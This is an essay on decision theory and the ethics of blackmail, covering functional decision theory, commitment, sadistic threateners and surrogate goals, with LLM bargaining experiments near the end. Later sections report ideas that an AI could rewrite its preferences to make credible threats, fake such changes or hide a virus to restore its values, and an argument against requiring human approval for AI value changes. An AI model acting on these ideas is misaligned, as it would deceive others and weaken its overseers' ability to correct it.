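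Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three targets: Carl, who follows causal decision theory; Eve, who follows evidential decision theory; and Fiona, who follows functional decision theory. When Carl gets the letter, he sees that the program is already running. He will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he pays. Eve pays for the same reason. The blackmailer started the program because he knew they would pay. Both would have paid to bind themselves to refuse, because the blackmailer would then have left them alone.

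Fiona asks what would happen if her way of deciding led her to pay. The blackmailer would foresee it and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. If her way of deciding led her to refuse, he would foresee that and never start it. She prefers the second result, so she would refuse, and no letter comes.

A perfect predictor would never send Fiona a letter, but an imperfect one might. Suppose he mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs Fiona $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. She therefore refuses with the letter in her hand, knowing that he has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If he made such mistakes more than 0.1 percent of the time, she would pay. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which she pays, which looks like a misprint for 0.11 percent.)

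That is a very demanding condition. In Newcomb's problem, you give up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, so the predictor only has to be right slightly more than 50.05 percent of the time. Fiona is risking $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so the blackmailer has to recognize refusers more than 99.9 percent of the time. Few people can predict strangers that well, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such dilemmas often, since computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

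The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so he should leave her alone unless he is more than 99.9 percent sure that she will pay. The shopkeeper's case is less extreme. With a demand of 30 and a possible loss of 100, refusing was worthwhile if seven in ten extortionists foresaw the refusal.

### A blackmailer who wants the secret out

In an otherwise identical case, the blackmailer would enjoy the disclosure so much that it would be worth $500 to him, even after his own losses. He would still rather have the $1,000, but he starts the program whatever he predicts.

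| Target's policy | Loss if he hates disclosure | Loss if he enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Fiona now pays, and so do Carl and Eve. When she imagines being someone who refuses, she has to imagine the program running anyway, because his decision didn't depend on hers. She refused the first blackmailer because he would have responded to her refusal by leaving her alone, not because she had a principle against paying.

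Sadism matters even if the blackmailer acts on it only occasionally. Suppose he exposes one in a hundred refusers for fun and leaves the rest alone. A policy of refusing then costs $10,000 on average, ten times the cost of paying. By the same arithmetic, if Fiona can't tell sadists from extortionists, she should pay everyone once sadists make up more than one in 1,000 of the people who might blackmail her.

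What remains is a question of price and assurance. In this example the program provides the assurance, since payment stops it automatically.

He could demand almost $1,000,000 if he predicted that Fiona would pay it. Her policy can therefore affect how much he demands, even though it can't affect whether he wants to hurt her.

Functional decision theory can also help someone buy off a sadist. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a person dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. Carl would see no point in paying once he was safe, so he can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves him there. Fiona would pay, so she gets the ride.

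Suppose the sadist makes a similar offer. He will destroy his only copy of the secret today if he predicts that the target will pay him tomorrow. Carl wouldn't pay after the copy was gone, so the sadist publishes it. Fiona would pay, and her secret is safe. Carl thus pays the extortionist, whom he could have kept away by being someone who refuses, and loses everything to the sadist, whom he could have bought off. (A sadist who reasoned as Fiona does could likewise make a believable promise, provided that his target was good at predicting him.)

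### A letter about termites

Refusing can also be right when nobody is threatening anything. In XOR Blackmail, a woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

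| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who would pay | No letter | Letter |
| She is someone who would refuse | Letter | No letter |

Eve pays because, once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites. If the chance of termites is 10 percent, a policy of paying costs her $900 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely. Carl refuses because paying can't remove termites. Fiona refuses because her decision affects only whether she gets a letter. An evidential reasoner who had settled her policy before any letter came would also refuse, since her choice of policy would not then be evidence about termites.

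The letter writer is greedy, but he is neither an extortionist nor a sadist, because he has no power over the harm. Real targets can make a mistake like Eve's when they look at what happened to other people. If shops that pay a gang have fewer fires, that is a reason to pay only if payment prevents fires. The difference may instead arise because the shops that can afford to pay are on safer streets.

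### Who commits first

In Mechanical Blackmail the blackmailer adapts to Fiona, whereas in Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, the target adapts to the blackmailer. The Baron can reveal his affair with the Countess, in which case each of them loses 100, or keep quiet. The Countess can pay him 10 or not. Before choosing how he will respond to her, the Baron works out what she would do if she took each of his possible tactics as settled.

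| Baron's tactic | What the Countess does | Baron's result | Countess's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Tell whatever she does | Doesn't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Tell only if she pays | Doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Tell only if she doesn't pay | Pays | +10 | −10 |

The blackmailer chooses the last tactic, his victim pays, and nobody hears about the affair. Armstrong adds that the blackmailer could even commit himself to burning down his own palace, since he never has to carry out the threat.

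Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's term "superior epistemic vantage" for the Baron's position. The Baron can choose a tactic that depends on what the Countess does, while she has to treat his tactic as fixed. Two people can't both be in this position toward each other, but a third person could be in it toward the Baron. The Countess's brother, for example, could commit to shooting the Baron if he blackmails her.

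One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* asked why the Countess couldn't already have committed never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron knew that she would never pay, he would do best to keep quiet. A further comment was that the model assumes such a commitment is credible, when making it credible is the hard part.

The order matters in a different way if the Baron is a sadist. Suppose the disclosure would be worth 20 to him, and he can ask for any amount. (He wouldn't accept 10, since he would rather tell.)

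| Who commits first | Countess's loss to an extortionist | Countess's loss to a sadist |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron | Just under 100 | Just under 100 |
| The Countess | 0 | Just over 20 |

If she moves first, she should commit to paying the extortionist nothing, which protects her from him entirely. If she did that with the sadist, he would tell and she would lose 100, so she does better to commit to paying him 21 for his silence and no more. With the sadist, moving first only lowers the price she pays.

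Committing first may not mean much between people who can predict each other. Several commenters imagined the two players as programs that could read each other's code. One pointed out that a program's code already determines how it will respond to every threat, whether or not it has announced a commitment. But this doesn't settle which of the two should adapt. The Countess wants to be someone who never pays, so that the Baron will give up, while he wants to be someone who always carries out his threat, so that she will pay. If neither adapts, he tells and they both lose 100.

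The argument for Fiona's policy has a gap. She escapes blackmail because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer starts his program only if he expects payment. An extortionist could try to become someone who starts it regardless, hoping that targets like Fiona would then treat him as they treat a sadist. One commenter proposed that the Countess give in only to blackmailers who would threaten her even if they were sure she would refuse, and only if nobody had made them that way to exploit this exception. The rule is sensible, but to follow it she would need to know how the Baron got his motives.

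### "You are being blackmailed"

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Fiona's refusal makes no sense once she has the letter. He imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and says that of course she should pay. People who refuse are less likely to get such letters, but he considers this irrelevant because she has already got one.

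One reply is that a blackmailer who could predict Fiona would never have written to her, so the case is impossible. Schwarz answers that the blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible. He also assumes that nobody will ever blackmail her again, so she can't be refusing for the sake of her reputation.

A subtler reply is that the blackmailer had to imagine Fiona reading the letter before deciding whether to send it, so as she reads, she may be the real Fiona or only the Fiona in his prediction. If she refuses, she is probably the predicted one. Schwarz is not persuaded, because he is sure that he is the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

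Schwarz's example is less damaging than it looks, because the demand is so small. If ruin would cost Fiona $1,000,000, a policy of refusing to pay $1 makes sense only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. Fiona would pay the $1 to a blackmailer who made that mistake once in 100,000 times, even though he would be very reliable by ordinary standards. But the objection still applies to the case where she gives up $1,000,000 to save $1,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that her refusal there is an odd conclusion.

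Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by pointing out that people like Fiona, who follow it, end up richer. Schwarz thinks that depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do much better. Fiona does better only when we also count the letters that refusers never get. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count those letters, but he doesn't think they settle what a person who has already received one should do. He also notes that somebody might single out followers of functional decision theory for punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, since it penalizes people for how they decide instead of for what they do, but they acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

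They also argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to refuse, it must be rational to act as if you had. Schwarz could answer that binding yourself in advance may stop the blackmail letter from being sent, but refusing once it has arrived can't. If an agent needs protection from blackmail, Schwarz would rather keep causal decision theory and change the agent's preferences, giving it enough pride to prefer ruin to paying.

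Fiona also faces a technical problem. She has to imagine her decision procedure giving an answer it doesn't give, which is like imagining a correct sum coming out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't satisfactorily explain how to do this, and call it their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose she is the kind of person who refuses. That supposition involves nothing impossible and would be enough to handle blackmail.

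*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later defense of functional decision theory, passed peer review and appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its publication doesn't settle the dispute over whether the way someone got into a situation should affect what she does there. Schwarz acknowledges that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. However, he and Fiona would both pay a sadistic blackmailer who will keep his word.

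### Conceding just rarely enough

Fiona could soften her policy by paying some of the time. Yudkowsky worked out how often to accept an unfair split in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and you think $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. His average gain is slightly below $5, so he would have done better to offer a fair split. If he offers only $1, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

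The same method works for threats. Let D be what the harmer gets if the target concedes, R what he gets if she refuses, and F what she thinks he should get. She concedes with a probability just below

(F − R) / (D − R)

For example, two drivers are heading straight at each other. Each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. The fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average gain of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other should swerve about 97 percent of the time. The aggressive driver then gains slightly less on average than he would from the coin toss, while his opponent avoids most of the crashes she would suffer if she never swerved.

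| Harmer or proposer | D | R | F | Concede just under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer who keeps $6 of $10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83% |
| Driver who won't swerve | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97% |
| Extortionist at the counter | 30 | −10 | 0 | 25% |
| Mechanical blackmailer | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Sadist at the counter, asking for 90 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 57% |

The rule largely answers Schwarz's objection. If a letter reaches Fiona by mistake, she can pay more than 99.9 percent of the time and blackmailing her will still be slightly unprofitable. The letter then costs her about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. This works only if the blackmailer knows how often she pays and cares about his average result.

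The shopkeeper benefits less, because a fire would cost the extortionist so little that she can pay him only about one time in four. If he has committed himself to his threat and comes anyway, she loses about 82 on average, not much less than the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

She also needs to know what the fire would cost him. If it would cost him 5 and she believes it would cost him 10, she will pay too often, and he will make an average of nearly 4 each time he threatens her. So the extortionist has to exaggerate both how little he would mind burning the shop, so that she believes his threat, and how much burning it would cost him, so that she pays more often.

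The sadist gets 20 from the fire when she refuses, so the shopkeeper can't make his visit unprofitable however rarely she pays. The rule can only discourage him from asking too much. If she thinks they should divide the joint gain of 80 from a deal equally, the fair price is 60, and she would always accept his original demand for 30. If he asks for 90, she pays slightly less than 57 percent of the time, and he would have done better to ask for 60. (She may reasonably feel that a fair price for not burning down her shop is nothing, but she can't hold him to that.)

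### Stones and boulders

A harmer might try to get around the rule by making himself completely unresponsive, like a stone with "Threat" written on it. Under the rule, the target treats the stone like any other threatener. If she knows the payoffs, she concedes as often as she would to a person in the same position, even though the stone won't react, because people who learned that she always gave way to stones would throw more of them at her. If she knows nothing about what the harmer stands to gain or lose, she never gives in.

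This last piece of advice seems absurd when a boulder is rolling toward your car. You don't know the boulder's payoffs, because it has none, but you should obviously swerve. The same is true of a charging animal that is not intelligent enough to predict what you will do.

The natural reply is that swerving for an ordinary boulder doesn't bring more boulders. Standing firm makes sense only if someone rolled the boulder, or turned himself into one, because he expected people like you to swerve. Similarly, a tenant who ignores "pay or I'll evict you" because he never gives in to threats will soon be evicted, since the landlord would rather replace him with a tenant who pays.

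The reply is right, but it weakens the advice about stones. Besides seeing what is coming toward her, the target has to find out why it is coming and whether it would have come if everyone had expected her to stand firm. A sadist who has always enjoyed fires, and whose choice of her shop had nothing to do with whether she pays, is like an ordinary boulder, except that she may be able to pay him to stop.

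An extortionist wants his victim to think that her refusal won't affect what he does, just as it wouldn't affect a boulder. He can give her that impression without changing his own character by sending someone who has no power to negotiate. Companies do something similar when they send complaining customers to a clerk who isn't allowed to give refunds. Arguing with the clerk won't get a customer a refund, but the company may stop relying on him if enough customers refuse to go away.

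## Changing one's preferences to threaten or to resist

Suppose the shopkeeper can see people's motives, and everyone knows that she refuses extortionists but pays sadists who can bind themselves to spare the shop. An extortionist gets nothing from her, but he would get 30 if he first made himself enjoy burning shops. Anyone who deals with a target like her therefore has a reason to become a sadist, because his threats will then look like offers to give up something he wants to do.

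She has an answer to this. The man wouldn't have changed himself unless he expected her to respond to the change, so she can treat his new taste as one more way of threatening her. In full, the argument from origins goes like this:

1. He acquired his taste for fires because he predicted that she would pay people who have it.
2. If her policy had been to refuse anyone who acquired the taste for that reason, and he had known it, he would have predicted no payment.
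3. He would then have had no reason to acquire the taste, and would have stayed at home.
4. So refusing self-made sadists protects her in the same way as refusing extortionists, and she should treat the two alike.

At the counter his v is +20, the same as a born sadist's. According to the argument, she should ignore that value and use his v from when he decided to change his preferences, which was −10.

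Paying only sadists looked like her best policy earlier, on the assumption that nobody could become a sadist on purpose. Here is her average loss per harmer if one harmer in ten is a born sadist, the others can become sadists at no loss to themselves, and everyone knows her policy.

| Policy | Extortionists can't change | Extortionists can become sadists |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 30 | 30 |
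| Refuse everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Pay all sadists | 3 | 30 |
| Pay only born sadists | 3 | 3 |

### What the change is worth to him

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a rational agent, including an artificial general intelligence, would rewrite its own preferences only if it expected the change to better satisfy its current ones. Usually it would expect this because other agents can affect how well it does and can see at least part of the change.

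For the extortionist, a new preference is another kind of commitment. Judged by his original preferences, it is worth adopting if the chance of payment is above one in four, just as it was worth hiring an associate to penalize him for going home.

Becoming a sadist is a clumsy way for the extortionist to commit to his threat, though, because he will also want to burn the shop after she has paid. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could instead make itself visibly honest when it blackmails. If the extortionist gave himself a loss of 40 for breaking his word, he would burn the stock after a refusal and leave it alone after a payment. This would work better than sadism on most targets, but not on a shopkeeper who pays only sadists, so her policy gives him a reason to adopt the more dangerous preference.

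He can also choose how strong his taste for harm will be. She could avoid rewarding a born sadist by paying him barely more than his v. But if a self-made sadist gives himself a v of 95, she would pay him 96 under the same rule, and all 96 would be profit by his original preferences.

The extorter does better still by only pretending to have changed his preferences. He collects 30 if she pays, and if she refuses, he loses nothing because he doesn't carry out the threat. Miller and colleagues expect machines to have the same incentive to pretend. A machine might even sincerely change its preferences after hiding a virus that will later change them back. Other agents would therefore demand evidence that is hard to fake, and machines might come to favor preferences that are easy to verify.

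### Where the argument gives way

The shopkeeper may be able to recognize a sadist without knowing whether he made himself one. She then has to pay all sadists or none, and in the table above she does better to pay none, so recognizing his motive doesn't help her. A self-made sadist will hide the change, perhaps by inventing a history of setting fires as a child, while a born sadist would like to show her a record of fires he lit when nobody was paying. Her problem is smaller if becoming a sadist does a person serious harm, because few people would ruin their character, and perhaps their marriage, for a payment of 30.

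The first premise also assumes foresight, but some harmful preferences evolved without it. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped develop a way to model such evolution, in which agents act on their preferences but material success determines which preferences spread.

In a simple version, cruel harmers burn a shop only if its owner refuses to pay, and ordinary harmers never burn anything. Burning a shop loses the harmer 10, which leaves him with fewer descendants, and his pleasure in the fire doesn't offset this. If targets can see who is cruel, a cruel harmer gains 30 from each target who pays and loses 10 on each who refuses, while ordinary harmers get nothing. Cruelty therefore spreads if more than a quarter of targets pay cruel harmers. If targets can't see who is cruel, ordinary harmers collect the same payments without the losses, so cruelty has no advantage.

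Miller and colleagues predict a more extreme version of this among machines that compete for the resources they need to survive. Each could gain an advantage by replacing a little more of its original goals with preferences that influence other machines. Unless they agreed on a limit, the survivors would end up with almost the same preferences and little of their original goals.

So cruelty can exist because targets paid, even though no one predicted that they would. But the shopkeeper should still treat a man whose cruelty evolved this way as she would a born sadist. Refusals by most targets over many generations might have kept people like him rare, but hers alone would have made no difference. The origin of his taste for cruelty gives her a reason to refuse only if the process that produced it depended on what she would do, whether through prediction or in some other way.

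The same goes for a man who made himself a sadist to collect from shopkeepers in another town and later moved to hers. She could refuse him anyway, because shopkeepers everywhere would gain if they all refused self-made sadists. But refusing would be a favor to other shopkeepers and would cost her 70 if he would have spared the shop for 30.

Suppose he did change his preferences because of her, but misjudged her. He now really wants the fire, so she will lose 100 if she refuses. Her position is much like Fiona's in Mechanical Blackmail when Fiona receives a letter by mistake. The difference is that the blackmailer's program does its damage only once, whereas this man may come back when she restocks.

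She could soften her policy by paying just under one time in four, the rate based on his original payoffs, so that becoming a sadist would still leave him worse off on average. If she used his new payoffs instead, she would treat his demand for 30 as reasonable and always pay it, so he would have gained by changing his preferences.

A more basic objection is that the harmer can refuse to adapt to her, just as the Baron could with the Countess. He could become a sadist without finding out her policy, and hope that she is the kind of person who pays. The argument from origins doesn't establish who will give way, because its first premise already assumes that he adapts to her.

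Other targets can help her by refusing to pay. A man who makes himself a sadist without checking whether any particular target will pay still needs more than a quarter of them to pay if he is to profit. If 80 percent of shopkeepers refuse self-made sadists, he can expect to lose 2 per visit (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10). This can deter him even if he doesn't know what this shopkeeper will do, as long as he knows how shopkeepers generally behave. But it is difficult to keep 80 percent of them refusing while some of their shops are being burned.

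### Hired cruelty and useful madness

An extortionist can also send someone more willing to do harm instead of changing his own preferences. Schelling, who had noted that sadists make believable punishers, describes milder versions of this in *The Art of Commitment*. Some people had proposed giving nuclear weapons directly to German troops, arguing that the Soviets would expect Germans to be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Sending a high-ranking officer to Berlin or Saigon in a crisis could similarly suggest that someone bolder than the politicians was now making the decision.

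If a hired sadist threatens the shopkeeper, she should ask about his employer's reasons. The sadist may have loved fires since childhood, but he is there because his employer expected her to pay. If a known policy of refusal would have kept the employer from sending him, she should treat the visit as extortion. The same reasoning applies to someone who builds a cruel machine to make threats for him. In both cases, the employer or builder must also be able to restrain the agent once she has paid.

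People can gain from seeming mad as well as from seeming cruel. Schelling takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police. He keeps one hand on a rubber ball that would set off the nitroglycerin in his jacket, and the police believe he would squeeze it. Their belief protects him whether he is, in Schelling's words, "a fanatic, or a faker, or a shrewd diplomatist."

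Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959. He told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word in chorus. Schelling didn't want his own government to rely on such performances, and thought it should get "something a little less idiosyncratic for 50 billion dollars a year" of defense spending. He argued that a government that has to look responsible can't look impetuous forever, and that it would sacrifice a lot by actually becoming fanatical to make its threats believable.

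Madness and sadism affect a target somewhat differently. The sadist at the counter enjoys doing harm, but he can still see that 30 is more than 20. A man who can't make that comparison might burn the shop whether or not she pays. Seeming mad can therefore make a threat to burn the shop more credible, while making an assurance that payment will save it less credible.

Daniel Ellsberg titled one of his 1959 lectures "The Political Uses of Madness" and used Hitler as his main example. But the political scientist Roseanne McManus has found more recently that a reputation for madness hurts leaders' general deterrence, meaning their ability to discourage others from starting disputes with them. It sometimes hurts them in crises too, though it may help under some conditions. Part of the reason may be that such leaders have trouble convincing others that they won't attack, and a neighbor that expects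 an attack whatever it does may prefer to arm itself. It is also possible that leaders get called mad because they are already in many disputes.

Targets of threats can also benefit from seeming mad. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats tried to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, what would happen to his country if he didn't give way in a dispute over oil. He reportedly wore pajamas and wept, and the diplomats weren't sure he understood them. Schelling remarks that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, so the threatener probably won't make it.

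### Learning to hate giving in

A target who doesn't want to rely on pajamas could change her preferences. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could change its own so that ever giving in to blackmail counts as a large loss, and make sure everyone knows. They also want to protect it from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens a harm so enormous that it seems worth paying to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

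The machine would still have to tell blackmail from ordinary trade. Miller and colleagues note that it shouldn't hate paying a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95, and that it may want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies. A general hatred of conceding would also stop it from buying off a sadist who keeps his word.

Stubborn preferences can also conflict. If two agents must agree on how to split $100, and each has made itself unable to bear getting less than $80, both get nothing.

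### Giving the harmer something harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal is a more indirect defense. The target comes to care about something that doesn't really matter, so that harmers will threaten that instead. The goal can be as pointless as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Baumann compares surrogate goals to honeypots in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

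According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later treated it as one of a class of "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

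Suppose the shopkeeper leaves a manager, human or machine, in charge of her shop. The manager has come to dislike seeing the man burn 10 of his own money exactly as much as seeing him burn the stock. The man can now say, "Pay me 30 or I'll burn 10 of my own money," and the manager is as likely to pay as before. But if the manager refuses and the man carries out his threat, he burns his own money instead of the shopkeeper's stock.

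| What the harmer burns after a refusal | Harmer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist burns the stock | −10 | −100 |
| Extortionist burns 10 of his own money | −10 | 0 |
| Sadist burns the stock | +20 | −100 |
| Sadist burns 10 of his own money | −10 | 0 |

The extortionist does equally well with either threat, so he will prefer to threaten his own money if the shopkeeper is even slightly more willing to pay in that case. He makes as many threats as before and collects as much. The surrogate goal protects the shopkeeper only when bargaining fails, when she would otherwise have lost 100.

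It does nothing to stop the sadist. If he switched from the stock to his own money, he would be 30 worse off after a refusal, so for him the switch isn't an improvement at all. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, has the harmer switch to the surrogate whenever carrying out that threat would cost him less than carrying out the original one. Burning the stock costs the sadist less than nothing. A harmless act would have to please him as much as the fire does, and what he enjoys about the fire is that it hurts her. (An arsonist who just likes fires might accept an empty barn.)

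Some sadists might still fall for a surrogate goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It openly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips, which is what the machine originally wanted. The trick works on enemies who want to frustrate whatever the machine cares about now. It fails on an enemy who remembers the machine's original goal and wants to frustrate that instead, just as a man who wants to ruin the shopkeeper has no interest in upsetting her manager.

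Even with extortionists, the two threats have to be about equally attractive, and the target may not know how attractive each one is. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a harmer who knows better than his target what he would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation. If some extortionists would lose only 5 by burning the stock, they will go on threatening the stock. The manager could get them to threaten the surrogate instead by giving in more readily to threats against it, but this would make threatening the shop more profitable for all extortionists.

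### Experiments and open problems

The first experiments on surrogate goals tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat as if it were a real one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third kind of threat was to do something pointless, such as spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

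Explaining the surrogate goal to a model and telling it to adopt the goal worked poorly. A method with three separate prompts worked much better. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then translates that threat into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translation. The last prompt leaves out the fact that the original threat was harmless, so this can't affect whether the model gives in. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, matched the responses to ordinary threats about as well as the three-prompt method.

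To check that the methods didn't change how models respond to burning money in general, Oesterheld and colleagues also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9.

These results come from models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the experimenters had to prepare them carefully. Some models never gave in to any threat at first, while others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the scenarios. More importantly, no harmer in the experiments chose what to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a target can respond to both threats in the same way, but not that a harmer would switch to the harmless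 one. Their definition of the problem also covers only harm that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing, which leaves out sadists.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's current agenda, published in April 2026, is mostly about whether agents would agree to such arrangements. A harmer may worry that a target with less to lose will bargain harder. DiGiovanni considers an agent that demands 60 percent of a disputed resource whether or not the other side cooperates, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't cooperate. Researchers haven't settled whether the other side should object to this. The agenda also covers simulated conflict, in which agents who fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, though this wouldn't satisfy a sadist either.

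DiGiovanni is also concerned that people or AI systems could rule out these options by accident. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments, and to encourage AI companies to keep the option of surrogate goals open. The effort is small so far. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists eight summer research fellows, one of whom is working on safe Pareto improvements.

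According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Timing would also matter with an extortionist who makes himself a sadist to be more frightening. If the manager already dislikes seeing him burn his own money, he can acquire a taste for doing that instead of burning shops, and it will serve him just as well. If the manager acquires this dislike only after the extortionist has learned to love burning shops, it will be too late to deflect him.
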